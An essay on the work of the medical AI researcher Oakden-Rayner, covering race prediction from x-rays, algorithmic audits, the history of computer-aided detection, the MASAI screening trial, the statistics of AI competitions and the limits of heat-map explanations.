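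*AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022) found that standard networks can tell a patient's race from an x-ray, which radiologists generally believe they can't do themselves. Oakden-Rayner was one of 23 authors. The earlier preprint, *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021), lists its authors alphabetically, so the order doesn't show how much she contributed.

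The team trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race, which they treat as a social category and not a biological one. For chest x-rays, the AUCs were 0.97 to 0.99 on patients from the same dataset and 0.91 to 0.98 on other datasets. They were 0.87 to 0.96 for whole chest CT studies and 0.81 for mammograms.

The researchers then tested possible explanations for how the networks predicted race. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of 0.55, breast density with age reached 0.61, and the labelled diseases reached at most 0.61. Age, sex, disease and body build together reached 0.65. Networks still scored about 0.95 after the team removed the brightest parts of the image, where most bone appears, and they did well on patients with no disease findings. One ninth of the image was usually enough. The networks also still performed well on images filtered so heavily that the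 radiologists on the team couldn't tell they were x-rays.

These tests make any single explanation from the list unlikely. They are weaker evidence against a mixture of causes, and the team accepts that several features together may contribute. Also, when the team trained a model on data with the same distribution of diseases in each group, its AUC was only 0.75. The lower score might be due to a smaller training set, or to models normally relying in part on disease.

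*Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, a 2022 study of heart ultrasound videos, reached a different conclusion about the cause. Its models predicted age and sex well at other hospitals, but they predicted race less accurately, and the race results did not carry over well. The researchers attribute the race predictions to known confounders. Ultrasound videos are too different from x-rays for this to overturn the x-ray findings, but it makes an undiscovered visual sign of race seem less necessary as an explanation. *Bias in vital signs?* (Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues, 2025) found that models could also pick up traces of race from vital signs alone.

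For patients, it matters more whether models use this information when they diagnose disease. In an experiment that appears in the preprint but is missing from the published article's list, Banerjee and colleagues took a network trained to detect disease, froze everything except its last layer, and trained a new last layer to predict race. The AUC was 0.86. The disease model therefore contained information about race, but a network can contain information that has little effect on its answers.

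Gichoya and colleagues cite earlier work in which chest x-ray models wrongly labeled Black patients and women as healthy more often than white patients and men. They also write that models "appear to make use of this capability" to produce different outcomes. This claim goes beyond their experiments, which they acknowledge did not establish any new disparities. *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification*, a 2025 mammography study, found no significant association between race and missed abnormalities. Unequal performance probably has to be measured separately for each model and task. Removing race from the images looks impractical because so much of the signal survived every attempt to degrade them.

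### The medical algorithmic audit

*The medical algorithmic audit* (Liu, Glocker and colleagues, 2022) sets out a procedure for this sort of search that a developer or hospital can follow. Oakden-Rayner was joint senior author with Alastair Denniston and carried out the example audit, on the hip-fracture model. The five-stage procedure adapts a framework that Deborah Raji and colleagues designed for technology companies auditing their own systems.

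The first is scoping, in which the developer defines what the system is for and which patients it suits, and the hospital checks that its own plans match. The hospital also writes down the benefit it expects, such as earlier surgery, and any outcome so bad that it must never happen.

During mapping, the developer lists known weaknesses of the system and its training data, while clinical staff trace what happens to the patient before and after the model produces a result. Together they produce a failure modes and effects analysis, an engineering method for listing what could go wrong. Each risk gets a priority number based on its severity, its likely frequency and how easily staff would notice it. The hip-fracture audit scored severity and frequency from 1 to 4 but left out detection because staff would have had trouble noticing most of the failures. The numbers only rank the risks, and Liu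 and colleagues warn against using them as a pass mark.

In the third stage, artifact collection, developers supply a description of the training data, earlier test results and, ideally, a way to run the model on new cases. The hospital describes its own data. Auditors have less need for the training images themselves, because a model can make almost no errors on those and still do badly in a clinic.

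The auditor then tests the model, first looking through the false positives and false negatives for anything they share, then measuring performance in subgroups. Some subgroups are standard, such as age and sex, while others come from the risk analysis or from the errors, as the abnormal hip bones did. In adversarial testing, the auditor tries to make the model fail, for example by altering the images.

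In the last stage, reflection, a developer can retrain the model, adjust its threshold or narrow its intended use. A hospital can't change the model, but it can add human checks, exclude certain patients or stop using it. Liu and colleagues point out that excluding a group may leave those patients with worse care than everyone else. The audit ends with a report and a date for the next audit.

Liu and colleagues leave open who should do this work, since few people have both the clinical and the technical skills. Subgroup results are as statistically uncertain as in the hip-fracture audit, and an auditor who tests many groups will find some bad results by chance. Liu and colleagues therefore recommend confirming any suspicious result in a larger sample.

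The most serious limit is that auditors find only the subgroups they think to examine or happen to recognise among the errors. Some subgroups never appear in the test data. A condition that affects one patient in 1,000 will be absent from a random sample of 400 about two times in three. There are far more patients once the system is in use, but hospitals often don't record the correct answer for each case, so many errors go unnoticed.

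Recent work has made clearer progress in measuring performance on known subgroups than in discovering new ones. *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification* accounts for the relationships between race, age and breast density, which most earlier evaluations treated as independent. After this adjustment, models were still more likely to miss architectural distortion, in which breast tissue is pulled out of its normal pattern. In cancer pathology, *Smart Lies and Sharp Eyes*, a review from January 2026, lists hidden stratification among the main reasons that models fail and recommends reporting sensitivity and specificity, with margins of error, for each subgroup. It suggests subgroups such as tumour grade, previous treatment and type of scanner. People already know to record these categories, which would not have been true of the chest drains in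 ChestXray14.

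## Public argument about testing, explanation and regulation

By July 2018, Oakden-Rayner was writing a blog on radiology and medical AI, which her profile at The Conversation describes as popular. She often wrote about new products, regulators' decisions or claims in the news, and usually spent several weeks on each post.

In her post *CT scanning is just awful for diagnosing Covid-19*, Oakden-Rayner called a report that CT finds 97% of cases "unfounded and unbelievable". In other posts she questioned the safety of software that sharpens quick, low-quality MRI scans, and praised a Chinese team for running a clinical trial that hardly anyone had noticed. When Medicare, a US public health insurer, agreed to pay hospitals up to $1,040 each time they used Viz.ai's stroke-detection software, she examined how the payments would work. At her example price of $25,000 a year, full payments for 25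 patients would cover the software.

Her latest known post is *No Doctor Required*, which the web developer Baldur Bjarnason (2023) shared in March 2023. In it she objected to the name "normal detector" because it suggests that a device handles only low-risk findings. To call an x-ray normal, the software must also rule out dangerous findings. Since then she has published her views mainly in joint papers, including the 2024 statement on AI tools by Brady and colleagues.

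### The safety argument

In *Medical AI Safety: We have a problem* (July 2018), which the blogger treszkai summarised with quotations, Oakden-Rayner warned that AI systems could now cause medical disasters. Combined with her later writing, the argument is roughly this:

1. Older computer-aided detection (CAD) did well in tests but did not help patients.
2. Newer systems act with less human checking.
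3. Regulators don't require trials that measure what happens to patients.
4. A system could therefore harm many people before anyone notices.

She set out the evidence on CAD in *The Rebirth of CAD* (2019), an editorial for radiologists. By 2010, American radiologists were using the software on more than 74% of screening mammograms. Several large trials found that at best it made no difference, and at worst it made radiologists less accurate and increased recalls and biopsies. Reading took about 20% longer because radiologists had to dismiss the false alarms, often half a dozen per exam. They could also be less likely to spot a cancer when the software had flagged nothing.

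She didn't conclude that new systems would fail too. In the editorial she wrote that deep learning, the neural-network method behind them, "vastly outperforms" the old techniques. At naming objects in photographs, the best older programs made five times as many errors as a practised person, and deep learning made about half as many as the person. But CAD had also done well in experiments, so a good result in the same kind of experiment is weak evidence that a new system will help patients.

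Her concern about human checking came from products already in use. The FDA had approved a system from IDx that examines the retinas of people with diabetes and decides, without a clinician, whether to refer them. Britain's National Health Service was using an automated smartphone service to advise people whether to go to hospital. Viz.ai's software alerted a stroke specialist, bypassing the general radiologist who would normally read the scan first.

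Oakden-Rayner proposed that regulators judge risk by how closely people supervise a system. The FDA had treated software that diagnoses disease as riskier than software that only marks suspicious spots. But a diagnostic program may be fairly safe if a radiologist checks every answer, while a program that measures a lung nodule may be dangerous if a doctor chooses treatment based on the measurement and nobody looks at the scan.

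Her early wording about trials was too strong. She worried that the FDA had approved the IDx system "without clinical testing", but Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, describes a prospective trial of an autonomous system for the same eye disease in 900 people with diabetes. The system had a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%, which met the FDA's targets. The trial measured accuracy, so it couldn't show whether using the system saved anyone's sight. She later made a more defensible version of the claim with Jared Dunnmon in *Improving Medical AI Safety by Addressing Hidden Stratification*, writing that no regulator was seriously considering drug-style trials before approval.

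Oakden-Rayner and Dunnmon proposed a stopgap that regulators could adopt without new laws. For each task, professional bodies would list the kinds of case that are dangerous to miss and that a model is likely to get wrong, and developers would report results for each kind. A pneumothorax detector, for instance, would have to work on patients without chest drains. Hospitals would then monitor errors after the product went on sale. Oakden-Rayner and Dunnmon still wanted randomised trials for the riskiest systems, but feared that regulators wouldn't consider them until after a tragedy.

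### The Swedish mammography trial

Others shared her worry about repeating the history of CAD. In a 2022 editorial described by UCLA Health, the physician Joann Elmore and a co-author warned that "we are failing to learn from our past mistakes in mammography". A large randomised trial has since tested AI in breast screening, where CAD had failed.

The MASAI trial assigned 105,934 Swedish women to one of two ways of reading their mammograms. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, AI software marked suspicious areas for the radiologists and gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one or two of them read it. The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, those diagnosed after a normal screening result and before the next screening was due. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening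 with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported this outcome, and Sánchez gives the detection rates from an earlier report.

| Outcome | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists also had 44% less reading to do. This is a much better result than CAD ever achieved, and it shows that AI can improve screening in practice.

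It is less clear how much the women benefited. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reported "fewer missed cancer cases", based on 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without it. But the true effect could be anything from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. The researchers set out to show that AI would not raise the rate of interval cancers by more than 20%, and they did.

About two thirds of the rise in sensitivity comes from finding more cancers at screening, and only a third from having fewer interval cancers afterwards. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. If the AI group had still found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 but had as many interval cancers as the control group (1.76 per 1,000), its sensitivity would have been 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.76), or 78.4%.

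Some of those extra cancers would presumably have appeared later and been harder to treat. Others might never have caused trouble, and doctors call detecting these overdiagnosis. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, favours the first explanation because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. That is encouraging, but small invasive cancers can also grow slowly. Sánchez points out that the trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

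MASAI therefore weakens any expectation that AI will repeat the failure of CAD. It has less bearing on Oakden-Rayner's worry about autonomous systems, since at least one radiologist read every mammogram. The trial took more than four and a half years, from first enrolment in April 2021 to the end of follow-up in December 2025. Few companies will want to wait that long, which fits her view that most products will go on sale without such a trial.

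Sánchez's review also includes a randomised trial in which a model's good test score didn't carry over to the doctors using it. On written cases, GPT-4, a language model from 2023, scored 92% alone. Doctors with access to it scored 76%, and those without it scored 74%.

### Whether anyone would notice the harm

David Lyell of Macquarie University and colleagues looked for harm in reports sent to the FDA between 2015 and 2021. They found 266 events involving devices that use machine learning, according to *When AI goes wrong* (2023), a podcast from the Royal Australasian College of Physicians. Patients were harmed in 45 of these events, but the researchers attributed only 28 of the 266 to the algorithm.

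These low numbers are only weak evidence of safety, because somebody has to notice a mistake before reporting it. If software wrongly clears an x-ray and no doctor looks at it, the disease will probably be discovered later and seem like an ordinary missed diagnosis. Sánchez describes a sepsis-warning model that hospitals were already using when outside researchers tested it and found an AUC of only 0.63.

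Human checking can also get worse as people come to rely on a system. In one study that Sánchez reviews, doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of colonoscopy patients before they started using AI, and in 22.4% when they later worked without it. The study had no randomised control group, so something else may have caused the drop.

Regulators rely heavily on people to catch AI's mistakes. The FDA, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs, according to a 2026 article in BMJ Future Health. The general-purpose generative AI that family doctors use and the risk scores that hospitals build for themselves are often unregulated, according to the same article.

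By 2019 Australia's national regulator had proposed taking a system's autonomy into account when judging its risk, and Oakden-Rayner welcomed the proposal in *The Rebirth of CAD*. In 2022 RANZCR still thought that existing regulation might "no longer be fit for purpose". In 2023 Oakden-Rayner told the *Sydney Morning Herald* that autonomous systems take some decisions away from the people who are legally and morally responsible for them. She said she did not object to such systems in principle, but "they obviously have to be tested very, very tightly".

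### Why she distrusts AI competitions

In *AI competitions don't produce useful models* (2019), Oakden-Rayner criticised another kind of test, the medical AI competition, in which organisers release some images for training and keep others back for scoring. Each team can usually submit only one or two models, which stops it from trying hundreds and keeping the one that scores best by chance. But she argued that if hundreds of teams each submit one model, the organisers still end up picking the luckiest.

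She explained this with coins. A fair coin has a 5.5% chance of landing heads at least 8 times in 10 flips. If 100 people each flip a fair coin 10 times, the chance that at least one of them gets 8 or more heads is over 99%, and that person will think the coin is special. Suppose one of the 100 coins is bent to land heads 60% of the time. It is better than the others, but it has only a 17% chance of reaching 8 heads, and at least one of the 99 fair coins will almost certainly reach 8 too.

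Her main example was a contest to outline pneumothoraces on chest x-rays. Organisers scored each model from 0 to 1 by how well its outline overlapped with an expert's, and the top two differed by 0.0014. She calculated that it would take 920,000 cases to show that this difference was real, but the contest had about 3,200. Correcting for 500 submissions raised the number needed to 2.6 million. In a pneumonia contest with 3,000 test images and 350 teams, the winner was significantly better only than models ranked 30th or lower.

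The post spread widely on Twitter and the technology forum Hacker News, and she added a note in reply to the criticism. She admitted the statistics were "wrong", though "wrong in the right direction", and said she had meant them only as an illustration. She had written the post in a day and regretted it.

Her most important error is that she seems to have calculated as if the two models were tested on different patients. All entries are tested on the same images, so only the cases on which two models disagree help show which is better. Suppose one model is right 91% of the time and another 90%. Researchers would need about 13,500 images per group to compare them reliably on separate groups of patients. If both models are tested on the same images and disagree on only 3% of them, about 2,350 images are enough.

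Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues (2025) allowed for this overlap in *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?*, which examined 347 papers from a leading conference. They estimated the probability that each paper's top-ranked model was no better than the runner-up. It was above 5% in 86% of the papers on classifying images and 53% of those on outlining structures. A typical outlining paper reported a lead of 0.01 on 62 test images, and the researchers calculated that it would need about ten times as many images.

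Their result also gives a rough correction to Oakden-Rayner's figure. The number of cases needed is inversely proportional to the square of the difference, so a lead of 0.0014, about seven times smaller than 0.01, needs about 51 times as many cases, or roughly 32,000. That is far below her estimate of 920,000 but still ten times what the contest had, so she was right that the contest couldn't reliably separate the top two.

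Her title claims more than this, and the numbers don't support it. If 350 equally good models, each right 90% of the time, were tested on 3,000 images, luck would typically move a score up or down by about half a percentage point, and the luckiest model might score between 91% and 92%. The organisers would overrate the winner slightly, but it would still be right 90% of the time on similar patients. By her calculation, the pneumonia contest also separated the winner from more than 300 other entries, which is useful information.

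For hospitals, the lack of external validation is a bigger problem, since competition images often come from the same sources as the training images.

Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation*, defend competitions for a different reason. Tests of generative AI are unreliable when the answers have leaked into the training data, and competition organisers have long experience of preventing leaks because they have to stop cheating. This is a real advantage, but a contest that keeps its answers secret can still have too few cases to rule out luck as the reason one leading entry beat another.

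### What a heat map can and cannot explain

Some doctors and lawmakers hope to make AI safer by requiring it to explain its answers. Oakden-Rayner had worked on such explanations herself. In an earlier blog post, *Explain yourself, machine*, she presented research on models that describe their findings in words, and asked whether these descriptions could convince people to trust the models. By 2021 she was more worried that explanations would convince people to trust models they shouldn't.

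Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) describe the problem in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*. Their main example is heat maps, which show the regions of an image that influenced a model's answer. Suppose a model reports pneumonia and the map highlights part of the lung. The model may have detected the cloudy area a radiologist would look for, or it may have responded to the edge of the heart or a texture produced by the x-ray machine. All of these could lie in the highlighted region. The doctor can see which region influenced the answer but has to guess which feature in it the model used, and people tend to assume it was the one they would have used.

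The map itself may also be wrong. Ghassemi and colleagues cite experiments in which untrained networks still produced reassuring maps. In others, researchers altered images so that the model gave a wrong answer, but the maps hardly changed. A doctor relying on the maps to catch mistakes would have missed these.

Even an accurate heat map only describes how the model behaved. The doctor still has to judge from medical knowledge whether that behaviour was reasonable for the patient. Ghassemi and colleagues therefore advise against requiring explanations for AI in clinics.

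They do think heat maps are useful for studying a model across many images. Maps from a skin-cancer model, for example, showed that it was responding to the ink marks surgeons draw around suspicious moles. Developers can tell from a pattern like that that something is wrong with the data.

For decisions about patients, they would rely on careful testing in varied populations, including randomised trials. They compare AI to paracetamol, which doctors prescribe with confidence because trials have shown that it works, although nobody fully understands how. The comparison is helpful but incomplete, because regulators want doctors to approve each AI output, while nobody asks them to approve the effect of each tablet. Even if a trial shows that a model is right 95% of the time, the doctor does not know from the trial whether the model is right about a particular patient.

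A doctor can look at an x-ray and form an independent opinion. That is much harder with predictions such as five-year survival, the subject of Oakden-Rayner's first models. Rejecting explanations for these predictions leaves the doctor with little to check, though a misleading explanation would hardly be better.

Other researchers have reached similar conclusions. *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (2021), published in *Science* a few months earlier, warns against requiring explanations that a second method produces after a model has given its answer. Ploug and Holm (2025) argue in *The Limits of Explainability in Health AI* that current concepts of explainability do not serve patients' interests.

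### Trial guidelines and professional standards

Oakden-Rayner helped write the 2020 guidelines for trials of AI systems. One part, SPIRIT-AI, covers what researchers should put in the trial plan, and the other, CONSORT-AI, covers what they should report afterwards. She also wrote a guide to such trials with Hugh Harvey that year. The guidelines can make trials easier to judge and compare, but they don't oblige a company to run a trial.

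Her professional college, RANZCR, has put more emphasis on checking systems already in use. Its 2020 standards recommend that each imaging department or practice appoint a radiologist with the skills to audit its AI systems regularly. The standards came out almost two years before the audit procedure that Oakden-Rayner developed with Liu and others, so they can't have been based on the published version. She and Dunnmon had already cited a draft of the standards with approval in their post on hidden stratification.

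Under RANZCR's ethical principles, which the RACP podcast quotes, the treating doctor is mainly responsible for decisions about a patient's care, but the hospital that chose the AI system and the company that made it may share that responsibility in some cases.
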